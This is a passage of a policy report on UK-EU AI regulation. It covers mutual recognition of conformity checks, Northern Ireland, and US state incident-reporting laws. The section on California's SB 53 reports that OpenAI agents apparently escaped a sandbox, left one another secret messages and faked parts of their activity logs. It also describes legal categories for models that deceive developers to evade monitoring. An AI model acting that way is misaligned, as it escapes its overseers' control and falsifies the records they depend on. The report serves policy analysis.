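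Some MPs want testing to decide whether a company may release a model. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds argued that AISI's analysis had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over three million sexualised images, and noted that even Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, wanted mandatory vetting. Grok is an imperfect example, because AISI concentrates on security risks and a mandatory test for bioweapons would not have caught the images. Parliament would therefore have to specify what the tests were for. It would also have to specify whether they covered only the underlying model or, as eWeek points out, an agent with its tools, login details and internet access.

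If AISI could block releases, it would have to defend each result in court, and the third exercise suggests that a company's lawyers would attack the temperature, the token limit and any lenient grading. Companies would also have more reason to launch in Britain late or not at all. A power to require access carries less of that risk, because companies already face a similar demand from the AI Office in a much larger market and would gain little by skipping the UK to avoid a matching one. The same law could permit sharing the results with the AI Office. Parliament should still keep the voluntary agreements, since a duty that applies to models on sale would not give AISI the early versions it sees today.

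## Mutual recognition of compliance

Officials can learn from an evaluation of a model, but the evaluation alone does not allow anyone to sell a product. Selling it depends on conformity assessment, the check before sale that a product meets legal requirements. Under mutual recognition, each side accepts the other's checks as sufficient for its own market. techUK wants the UK and the EU to negotiate mutual recognition for AI. Its value would depend on which AI products need an independent check, and many do not.

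### Which AI products need an independent check

From December 2027, the supplier of a new recruitment program will have to complete a conformity assessment before selling it in the EU. For most of the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the supplier carries out the assessment itself. It checks its quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration, registers the program in an EU database and applies the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. A UK supplier can do all of this from the UK, and its main extra burden is having to appoint a representative established in the EU.

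However, if a product already needs independent approval, as many medical devices do, a notified body must assess its AI along with the rest of the product. A notified body is a testing organisation approved by an EU country. The maker of the scan-reading program would therefore need a notified body's assessment before selling a new version in Lille. Some biometric systems, such as face recognition, also need this assessment unless the supplier has fully applied the relevant European standards.

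General-purpose models need neither a conformity assessment nor a CE mark. Their developers have to assess and reduce risks, but nobody certifies the model before release, so an agreement to recognise certificates would not affect the models behind chatbots. It would save the maker of the scan-reading program a good deal of trouble, but it would save the recruitment supplier not much more than the cost of its representative.

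### Recognising a test or recognising a rule

The EU has mutual recognition agreements with several countries, including Canada, Australia and Japan. Each side accepts certificates from testing bodies located in the other, but mostly doesn't recognise the other's rules, so those bodies test products against the rules of the importing country. For example, an Australian body can certify that a machine meets EU requirements. Such an agreement needs both sides to trust the testers' competence, and it needs a procedure for appointing and removing them.

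Recognising each other's rules is a much bigger step. Since 1998, Australia and New Zealand have let most goods that can legally be sold in one country be sold in the other, even where the two countries' requirements differ. This means each government has to accept the other's judgement about what is safe enough.

Recognition of tests would let a laboratory in Leeds certify the scan-reading program under the AI Act for hospitals in Lille. Recognition of rules would let the recruitment supplier sell in Lyon because it had met British requirements for high-risk AI. Britain has no such requirements, so the EU would be exempting British companies from its own law, and it is hard to imagine any EU government agreeing to that.

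Article 39 of the AI Act allows testing bodies established under the law of a non-EU country to do the work of notified bodies if the EU has concluded an agreement with that country. The bodies must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies, such as independence and expertise, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. A British laboratory can't apply under Article 39 without such an agreement, and the EU's member states would first have to authorise the Commission to negotiate one.

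Signing an agreement may not be enough either. The EU and the United States signed one in 1998 that covered medical devices, among other products, but the medical device part never came fully into operation.

One-sided recognition requires no negotiation. After Brexit, the UK planned to replace the CE mark in Great Britain with its own mark, UKCA. Businesses objected to paying for two checks, and in 2024 the government made its acceptance of the CE mark indefinite for toys, machinery and many other goods. A French toymaker can now sell in Manchester with only a CE mark. The EU does not recognise British checks in return, so a British toymaker selling there must still use an EU notified body wherever EU law requires one.

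As a side effect, the policy would give British consumers some of the AI Act's protection without the UK passing an AI law. A CE mark covers every EU law that requires one, so from August 2028 a new CE-marked toy whose AI counts as high-risk should already comply with the Act when it reaches a British shop. But British inspectors would have no power to enforce the Act if they found that the toy's AI fell short of it.

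### What the UK could offer in exchange

The main obstacle to a recognition agreement is that the UK has no conformity assessment regime for AI. A French company selling recruitment software in Leeds does not have to pass a British AI check, so the UK has none to waive. If the EU let British laboratories certify products under the AI Act, its own laboratories and exporters would gain almost nothing in return.

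The UK has a plan for a voluntary market in AI assurance, meaning independent checks that AI systems work as intended. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) presents assurance as a way of building confidence in AI. A consortium to continue this work launched in June 2026. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium's first-year tasks include writing a voluntary code of ethics for people who check AI systems and a framework of the skills they need.

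UKAS, which accredits the UK's testing and certification organisations, is developing accreditation for those that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification shows that a company has orderly procedures but not that a particular recruitment program, for example, treats applicants fairly, so it could not replace an assessment under the AI Act.

Article 39 requires competent testing bodies and an agreement, but it does not require the other country to have an AI act. The UK would need a reliable way to appoint and supervise the testers, and UKAS already does something similar for other products. The lack of a British regime is therefore a problem mainly because it weakens the UK's bargaining position, which better laboratories would not change.

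Medical devices are the exception, because the UK requires checks on them and could in principle agree with the EU that each side will recognise the other's checks. But Great Britain already accepts CE-marked devices, so EU manufacturers have most of what they would want from a deal. The policy had a good reason, since it kept devices available to British hospitals, but it left British negotiators with less to offer.

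### Why the EU has refused before

The Trade and Cooperation Agreement has no general mutual recognition of conformity assessment, only a few narrower provisions, such as recognition of each side's inspections of medicine factories. In 2020 the UK asked for an agreement on testing bodies like the one the EU has with Canada, and the EU refused. Michel Barnier, then the EU's chief negotiator, asked publicly why the EU should help the UK remain a certification hub for the single market, when British bodies held 15% to 20% of the EU's certification business.

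The refusal worked from the EU's point of view. BSI, the British standards body, which also runs a large testing business, now certifies medical devices for the EU market from Amsterdam. Other British testers can do the same if they can afford an office in the EU. The EU keeps the jobs and supervises the work directly. AI does not obviously change that calculation, but a shortage of testers might. If too few notified bodies could assess AI by August 2028, manufacturers in Germany and France would have their own reasons to want British laboratories approved.

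Switzerland's experience shows the drawbacks of a closer arrangement. Its agreement with the EU, in force since 2002, covers 20 product sectors, and in most of them the EU treats Swiss law as equivalent to its own. The agreement needs updating whenever EU law changes. In May 2021 Switzerland ended talks on a broader treaty with the EU. New EU rules on medical devices took effect the same day, and the Commission declined to update that section of the agreement. Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives in the EU, and Swiss testing bodies lost their recognition, although Swiss devices and testing had become no less safe.

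A package negotiated in 2024 would restore the updates. In exchange, Switzerland would keep its law in step with EU rules as they change in the sectors concerned, a commitment known as dynamic alignment. Even Switzerland has not sought such an arrangement for AI. In February 2025 its government decided to adapt existing laws sector by sector, much as the UK has done, instead of adopting an equivalent of the AI Act.

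Dynamic alignment also brings in the EU's Court of Justice. The EU insists that only this court can give binding interpretations of EU law, so any country that applies EU law in exchange for market access has to accept them. The UK accepted this for food. Edelman Global Advisory's *UK–EU Relations*, a consultancy's analysis, explains that an arbitration panel would settle disputes, subject to the court's ultimate jurisdiction. In return, the UK gets an early say while the EU prepares new rules, but no vote.

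An agreement limited to testing bodies should not need any of this. Joint committees run the EU's agreements with countries such as Australia, and those countries follow their own law. A British government that objected to a role for the court could still accept an agreement under Article 39.

### Using the same technical standards

Technical standards offer a partial route that does not require a treaty. The AI Act sets general requirements, such as "appropriate" accuracy, and leaves the detail to European standards. The Commission requests a standard, and two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write it. Once the Commission accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a product built to it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

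CEN and CENELEC are associations of national standards bodies, including some from outside the EU. BSI kept its membership after Brexit, and Niestadt lists its work there among the ways the UK and the EU still cooperate on AI. Members must adopt European standards as their own national standards and withdraw any that conflict. BSI should therefore publish the same European AI standards as its French counterpart.

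The presumption applies wherever the company is based. The recruitment supplier could design its program in Leeds to the British edition of the standard, sign its own declaration and benefit from the presumption in Lyon. A face recognition supplier gains more, because it can avoid the independent check by applying the standards in full. An agreement under Article 39 would only let that supplier choose a checker closer to home.

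But companies cannot yet rely on the European standards, whose lateness was one of the EU's reasons for delaying the high-risk rules. BSI's experts help draft them, but under EU rules the decisive votes on standards the Commission has requested belong to bodies from the EU and the wider European Economic Area. In the UK, a standard has no legal force unless a law or a regulator refers to it. British regulators could do so without waiting for Parliament to pass an AI act, for instance by naming the European standard in their guidance as one good way to test recruitment software for bias.

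### Northern Ireland

The Windsor Framework lists the EU laws that apply in Northern Ireland. The AI Act came later and can be added only if the UK and the EU agree in the joint committee that oversees the Framework. After the May 2025 summit, the committee's two chairs took stock of talks on what the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act mean for the Framework, and agreed to work "towards a conclusion at pace", according to a UK government press release. They do not appear to have announced a conclusion by early December 2026. The passage on Northern Ireland in the summit statement that the Council of the European Union published in November promises faster delivery of safeguards for the single market, but does not mention AI.

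The problem is clearest with medical devices, whose EU rules already apply in Northern Ireland. From August 2028, a new version of the scan-reading program will need to meet both the device rules and the AI Act before a hospital in Dublin can buy it. If the AI Act stays off the list, the program will need to meet only the device rules in Belfast. The EU might worry about programs reaching the Republic through Northern Ireland without the AI check. But a border is a poor place to stop software, and it would be nothing new for an Irish hospital to ask for proof of compliance with the Act.

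The Framework concerns goods, so the case for adding the recruitment program looks weak, since employers use it over the internet. The two sides could apply the AI Act only to AI inside goods that the list already covers. That would limit the disruption, but a developer might have to comply with the Act in Belfast for a talking toy and not for a chatbot that gives the same answers.

Under UK law, British ministers generally cannot agree to add a new EU act to the list until the Northern Ireland Assembly has voted for it with support from both unionists and nationalists. The vote is not required in exceptional circumstances, or if the act would not create a new regulatory border with Great Britain. An AI check required in Belfast but not in Liverpool would be the sort of difference that unionists oppose. But if the UK refused to add the act, the Framework would allow the EU to take "appropriate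 remedial measures".

If the AI Act applied to goods in Northern Ireland, a British authority would have to enforce part of it for the first time and would receive some reports of serious incidents. There might be few reports about medical devices, because the Act's reporting duty for them is narrow.

Northern Ireland also has a small, working example of recognition. British testing bodies can still check goods against EU rules for sale there, and the manufacturer adds a UKNI mark next to the CE mark. The product can then be sold in Belfast but not in Dublin, even though it was tested against EU rules. This suggests that the EU's refusal to recognise British testing has little to do with whether the testers are competent.

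### What the summits have agreed on AI

The UK and the EU agreed almost nothing on AI at their first summit after Brexit, in May 2025. Niestadt notes that the joint statement did not explicitly mention digital policy. The accompanying *Common Understanding*, which set out the plans for food and carbon, commits both sides to "respect each other's decision-making autonomy", according to the UK government's *UK-EU Summit* (2025).

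The 2026 review of the Trade and Cooperation Agreement was the next formal opportunity. In a joint statement before the second summit, the EU and UK DAGs (2026), made up of business groups, trade unions and other organisations that advise on the treaty, called for the review to produce "clear and measurable deliverables". The leaders' conclusions in November did not reopen the treaty's rules on testing.

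The second summit went a little further on AI. Edwicker's *FAQ* (2026), a summary for the campaign group Best for Britain, lists a commitment to promote the safe and responsible development and use of AI before the UK takes on the G20 presidency in 2027. The leaders also plan the Digital Partnership and say they want to cooperate on technology "while safeguarding our regulatory autonomy" (quoted in ITPro's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*). Neither Edwicker nor techUK reports any commitment by the UK and the EU to recognise each other's AI checks.

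Canada's experience is a fair guide to what a Digital Partnership can deliver. According to *EU–Canada Digital Partnership Council*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the two sides signed memorandums of cooperation on AI and on digital credentials, such as electronic proof of identity. Memorandums are useful for exchanging staff and methods, but they don't give companies a right to sell anything. Canada's agreement with the EU on testing bodies came from their trade treaty and covers ordinary products.

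The summit offers another precedent. techUK reports that in supply chains where the two sides agree to cooperate, possibly including emerging technologies, the UK would "ensure outcomes consistent with the relevant EU measures". The UK would have to achieve the same result but would not have to copy the EU's text. Under a similar promise on AI incidents, for example, British law would make developers report the same escapes and deaths as EU law does. Neither side has proposed this, but a government that dislikes the AI Act would find it more acceptable than dynamic alignment.

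### The argument inside the UK

techUK published its proposals in September 2026 and launched them at the residence of a British ambassador in Brussels, before officials from both sides (as the event page for techUK's *Towards a UK–EU Partnership for a New Age* (2026) describes). The report calls for mutual recognition agreements and an "AI assurance partnership" between AISI and the AI Office, according to MLex's *Separate UK, EU tech sovereignty pushes risk fragmentation, lobby group says* (2026). It warns that separate British and European drives for control over technology could split the market.

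A partnership between AISI and the AI Office would help different companies from those helped by recognition agreements. The two bodies deal with the developers of the most capable models, which need no certificate. Recognition agreements would help makers of medical devices and some biometric systems, which AISI does not certify. The partnership could therefore succeed without making mutual recognition any more likely.

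*UK diplomats back closer EU AI ties, urge more European computing power* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that senior British diplomats at the launch backed closer ties with the EU on AI. They emphasised building more computing power together to compete. A government can support that kind of cooperation much more easily than mutual recognition, and none of the diplomats' reported remarks went as far as techUK's request.

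Technology ministers had openly worried about alignment a few months earlier. In April, while Keir Starmer was prime minister, newspapers obtained a plan for a law that would let the UK adopt EU rules without full parliamentary approval each time. Ministers then briefed the Financial Times against it. *UK Tech Ministers Opposing Government Plans to Align with EU AI Rules* (Chandler, 2026) quoted an unnamed source who said the country's "more laissez-faire approach" had attracted investment. City AM's *Starmer’s Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation* reported that another official feared losing the "freedom to flex" between Brussels and Washington.

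Some of these worries have weak support. Chandler notes that British firms raised £7.2 billion in the first three months of 2026, which fits the ministers' account, but technology investment was also strong that quarter across Europe, including in countries where the AI Act applies. The ministers also feared that alignment would subject the UK to EU "Made in Europe" rules for public contracts, but the main bill on those rules excluded AI from its list of strategic sectors at the time.

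In her Mais lecture as Chancellor in March, Rachel Reeves said that alignment with the EU would be the rule, but that the UK might need autonomy in sectors with unique characteristics or strategic importance, and she singled out AI. In *Data mining exposes the tension between EU alignment and AI ambition*, Menon accepts that AI has great economic potential but doubts that the UK uses its freedom well. His example is the copying of text and data to train and run AI. EU law generally allows companies to do this unless the copyright owner objects, while the UK was still debating its rule years after leaving the EU. The same could be said of AI conformity, where British ministers have defended their right to write different rules for high-risk systems but have not yet written any.

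Andy Burnham wants closer relations with Europe than Starmer did, but has kept the exception for AI. In November his government said it had no intention of aligning with the AI Act and would not accept EU rules on AI as a condition of better relations. European Pravda's *Велика Британія "не має наміру" пристосовуватися до правил Євросоюзу щодо ШІ* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one official feared President Trump might respond to alignment by cutting off AISI's access to American models. On 2 December Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek international agreement on safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law. Four days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned that extra rules could make it harder to use the best American systems, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain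 Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

AI is not the only exception. Bloomberg's *Burnham Rejects EU Financial Rules Showing Brexit Reset’s Limits* reports that officials called dynamic alignment in financial services a red line. The banking trade body UK Finance counts AI among the areas where Britain has gained by diverging. The Conservatives and Reform UK oppose dynamic alignment on principle, because the UK would have to follow rules it had no say in making. A future government of either party could therefore undo whatever Burnham agreed. The EU has reason to consider that before it reorganises its testing system.

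The EU also has a long-standing objection to "cherry-picking", in which a country chooses the parts of the EU market it likes while rejecting the obligations that come with them. Labour has ruled out rejoining the single market or the customs union, and accepting free movement of people. The Centre for European Reform's *EU-UK Relations* (2026) describes the 2025 summit statement as largely a recitation of points the two sides already agreed on. The later deals on food and carbon show that the EU will make exceptions when the UK adopts its rules or a system very close to them.

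### What alignment would gain and cost

Alignment on AI is usually compared with alignment on food. British food exporters need certificates and face physical checks at the border, and the government expects the food deal to be worth up to £5.1 billion a year. Software does not face these border checks. A British supplier of recruitment software already has to meet the AI Act to sell in the EU, and would still have to after the UK aligned. Alignment would save that supplier nothing unless the EU also made a concession, such as dropping the requirement for an EU representative.

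Alignment would increase costs for suppliers that sell only in the UK, which would have to meet high-risk rules for the first time. It would also give job applicants in Manchester the protection that applicants in Dublin are due to get. That protection is a respectable argument for alignment, perhaps the best one, but it concerns safety and fairness, while techUK's case is mostly about trade.

Companies that sell in several places would still welcome fewer sets of rules. Mondaq's *AI Governance At A Crossroads* points out that one system used in London, Paris and New York may face three compliance regimes. Aligning the UK and EU regimes would save companies more if the UK passed its own AI law, because they would otherwise have to maintain two sets of documents instead of one. Agreeing on common requirements would be cheapest before such a law passes.

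Mutual recognition would also leave larger barriers in place. ITPro reports techUK's estimate that proposed EU sovereignty rules could cost British firms around £20 billion in public contracts. TechUK is a trade body campaigning against those rules, so its estimate may be high. Even so, a supplier would gain little from a French ministry accepting its certificate if the rules barred the ministry from hiring it.

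Committing to follow EU rules would reduce the UK's flexibility, as the EU's own record shows. If the UK had promised in 2024 to follow the AI Act, it would have spent two years preparing for August 2026 and then had to legislate for the EU's postponement. It could not have kept the earlier date for British applicants without breaking its promise. However, the ministers who value flexibility have not yet decided what they want to use it for. The risk of retaliation from Washington is harder to judge because the concern comes from one anonymous official, though the halt to AISI's testing in September makes it reasonable.

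### Which routes could work

The table lists the routes from the most to the least feasible.

| Route | Who would have to act | What companies would gain | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the EU's own procedures, through a representative or an EU office | Companies alone | Access to the EU market at full cost | Available now |
| Common European standards | BSI, its European partners and the Commission | One set of technical requirements; no independent check for some biometric systems | Under way, but late |
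| UK acceptance of AI Act compliance as evidence | British ministers, regulators and public buyers | One set of documents for both markets | Possible at any time |
| Assurance partnership between AISI and the AI Office | Both governments, without a treaty | Fewer repeated tests for the developers of the most capable models | Plausible from 2027 |
| Agreement on testing bodies under Article 39 | The UK, the EU's member states and the European Parliament | Certification in the UK, mainly for medical AI | Unlikely before 2030 |
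| Dynamic alignment with the AI Act | Both sides, by treaty and new British law | One rulebook, and possibly recognition | Ruled out by the UK government |

Ministers have neglected UK acceptance of AI Act compliance more than any other route. The UK has no AI checks of its own to waive, so acceptance would work through guidance and public procurement. An NHS trust could ask suppliers of scan-reading software for their AI Act documents, and the equality regulator could treat a supplier's bias tests under the Act as good evidence that it took care. Small British firms with no EU customers would need another way to provide such evidence, or the policy would shut them out of UK public contracts.

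If the UK passed an AI law with compulsory checks, it would have something to offer in negotiations, and the EU could more easily justify an agreement on testing bodies. If those checks were based on European standards, UK laboratories could learn to do the work that Article 39 of the EU AI Act requires, and EU officials could inspect their record before deciding whether to trust them.

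## The United States, the G7 and the G20

Most of the companies that build the most capable AI models are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A UK-EU arrangement could cover what these companies report to European authorities, but it would not give the UK or the EU access to what they report to American officials. No federal law specifically requires developers to report AI incidents, so the existing American duties come from the states.

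### What California requires

California's law on advanced models took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

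- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to draw out this behaviour do not count.

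A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

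The Hugging Face breach did not meet this test. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators so on 10 August, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The breach fell outside the first three categories because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth category has an exclusion for safety evaluations, and it covers only tests designed to draw out deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates this exclusion when it explains the outcome partly by saying that the law excludes safety evaluations.

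The fourth category is more arguable. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate the breach, and METR reported in late August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The exclusion for deception tests would probably not apply, because OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. The question would then be whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Snow answered before METR published its report. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

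SB 53 is stronger than the EU AI Act in one respect, because it has no exemption for models still in research. Large developers must also send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. If an unreleased model killed somebody, the developer would have to report it to the state, but its duty to tell the AI Office would be open to dispute.

California may lower its threshold for reporting AI incidents. In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. Their recommendations, published on 18 November, include wider incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI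 safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor and the legislature will probably decide whether to adopt them.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after negotiations that brought its definitions close to those in California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's four kinds of incident but not its 15-day reporting deadline.

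| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (Article 55 and the Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate limit |
| Stolen weights | Only if death or injury results | Only if death or injury results | 5 days |
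| Unreleased models | Covered | Covered | Disputed |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

In both states the fines for failing to report apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

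Suppose that in 2028 thieves copy the weights of an American model, and a month later they use the copy to shut down a hospital in Leeds, where a patient dies. A developer that has signed the EU's Code must report the theft to the AI Office within five days. It has no duty to report to New York or California until the patient dies. It must then report to New York within 72 hours of having reason to connect the death with the theft, and to California within 15 days of discovering that the theft led to the death. Neither state's law requires the victim to be in the United States. The hospital would report the disruption to its British regulator, but the developer would have no duty to tell anyone in Britain.

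California's officials could not simply pass the report to London either. SB 53 lets them send reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but lists no foreign authority. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which the act does not define. The phrase arguably covers British and European regulators, though a cautious official would want legal advice first. Neither law stops the developer from sending London and Brussels a copy of its own report, so the companies are again the easiest route.

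A copy of a report filed in either state might contain little information, because both states ask for only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Neither has a separate field for the model's name or version, although New York's office can add requirements by regulation. A UK-EU form should also ask about internal use, because the dispute over the AI Act's research exemption depends on the answer.

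California must also publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports it receives, beginning in 2027. The first summary may contain little. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### Accepting another government's rules

SB 53 contains a clause that lets a developer meet its reporting duty by following a federal standard instead. It works as follows:

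1. The Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. It need not require any report to California.
2. A developer declares that it will comply by following the designated standard.
3. California then treats the developer as meeting the state duty for as long as it follows the federal standard. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks California law.
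4. If the federal standard no longer qualifies, the office must withdraw the designation.

Under this clause California would accept another government's rules, which goes further than accepting its test certificates. The state risks little by doing so because it keeps its own power to punish and can withdraw its acceptance without negotiating. Even a voluntary federal document could become enforceable in California against a developer that had chosen to follow it.

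The clause has not really been tested, because there is no federal reporting duty to designate. It could also leave California with no reports. New York's version corrects this by requiring developers that use the federal route to send the state a copy of each report at the same time.

A British law could adapt New York's version, with the EU in place of the federal government. Parliament would require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and ministers would designate Article 55 together with the Code of Practice. A developer that reported to the AI Office would then only have to send a copy of its report to a British authority. The UK would not need a treaty, an information gateway or recognition from the EU.

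Ministers could withdraw the designation at any time, the EU's court would have no role in Britain, and a developer that disliked the EU standard could follow the British one. Opponents in Parliament would probably still say that the designation amounts to alignment with the AI Act. The harder problem is that British officials would have to reassess the designation whenever the EU revised its Code.

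### Federal policy and the bills in Congress

The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary measures. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of American rules, describes it as a framework for government cyber security evaluations. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord mostly contains voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. A White House body called the SI Force has since given developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. None of these measures appears to require incident reports.

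The federal approach is becoming less voluntary. In June, the Commerce Department banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, one of the new bills, which would require approval before release, would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

There are three main bills, and each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

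- The FRONTIER Act, from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have developers report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Trahan is rewriting it to widen incident reporting, and Obernolte has not yet backed the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create the licensing system.
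- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican.

A narrower bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers to report security breaches and incidents to the Commerce Department, according to *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world* (Kyler, 2026).

A federal reporting duty would simplify matters. California could designate it, New York would receive copies, and the UK and the EU would have one American counterpart instead of two state offices. CAISI, which tests models and has already evaluated one jointly with AISI, is part of the same department.

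But Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and he can veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, so about 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts some openings for legislation because both parties are interested, but calls the scope and timing of that legislation uncertain.

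### Attempts to override the states

State AI laws might not last until Congress passes a federal one. The industry and the White House have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI, so far with limited success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous.

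Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. It adds that Colorado had by then replaced that act with a weaker one, while facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency can override state law without Congress, which seems the stronger legal position where an executive order is the only basis for doing so. But Colorado's change suggests that the threat of litigation can lead a state to weaken its law before a court rules.

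As introduced, the FRONTIER Act also matched the industry's position. It would have barred states from placing new duties on developers in three areas, including incident reporting. Trahan's rewrite would let stronger state laws stand, and none of the three main bills now overrides them.

The White House has also directly opposed a state bill that included incident reporting. In February it told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican legislator's bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which died in the Utah Senate, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. British ministers therefore cannot assume that Washington would welcome a duty modelled on California's just because it began in America.

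### How Washington responds to EU enforcement

The Commission's planned investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tension with the United States, Bloomberg reports, because Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. In February 2025 he signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and rules that burden American companies. In September 2025 he threatened a trade investigation after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business.

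The US response targeted companies and individuals more directly that December, after the Commission fined X €120 million under its law on online platforms. The US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named the French AI developer Mistral as a possible target. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the platform law, and two British campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

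These disputes were about competition and platforms. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone yet under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so nobody knows whether Washington would react to such a fine the same way. It might react less strongly, because the summer's breaches alarmed many American politicians and California's attorney general is investigating OpenAI. But Trump considers the companies involved the most important to competition with China.

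A quarrel between the United States and the EU would hurt Britain even if Britain had no part in the EU's decision. AISI's access to models has already proved to depend on the White House. The United States has also linked technology to unrelated trade disputes. In December 2025 it suspended a three-month-old technology partnership with the UK, reportedly because it was unhappy with talks on issues such as food standards and Britain's tax on digital companies.

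Closer cooperation between the UK and the US on defence does not guarantee cooperation on evaluating AI models. Burnham announced an AI partnership between the two countries' defence ministries on 22 September 2026, according to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. In the same month, the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold their newest models from AISI.

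These examples show that Washington retaliates over fines, taxes and rules that cost American companies money. None of them involved two authorities exchanging information. An exchange of incident reports between the UK and the EU would probably attract little attention unless a British report helped the Commission to fine an American company. A promise not to use shared reports as evidence, which companies would want anyway, would reduce that risk.

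### What the G7 and the Council of Europe require

The G7 is a group of seven large democracies, including the UK, the United States, France, Germany and Italy, and the EU takes part in its meetings. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. One of the code's eleven actions is to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents responsibly. Since February 2025, the OECD has run a reporting framework through which companies describe how they follow the code.

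Twenty organisations filed in the first round, which the OECD published that April. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NEC, and a secondary school. Meta and xAI did not file.

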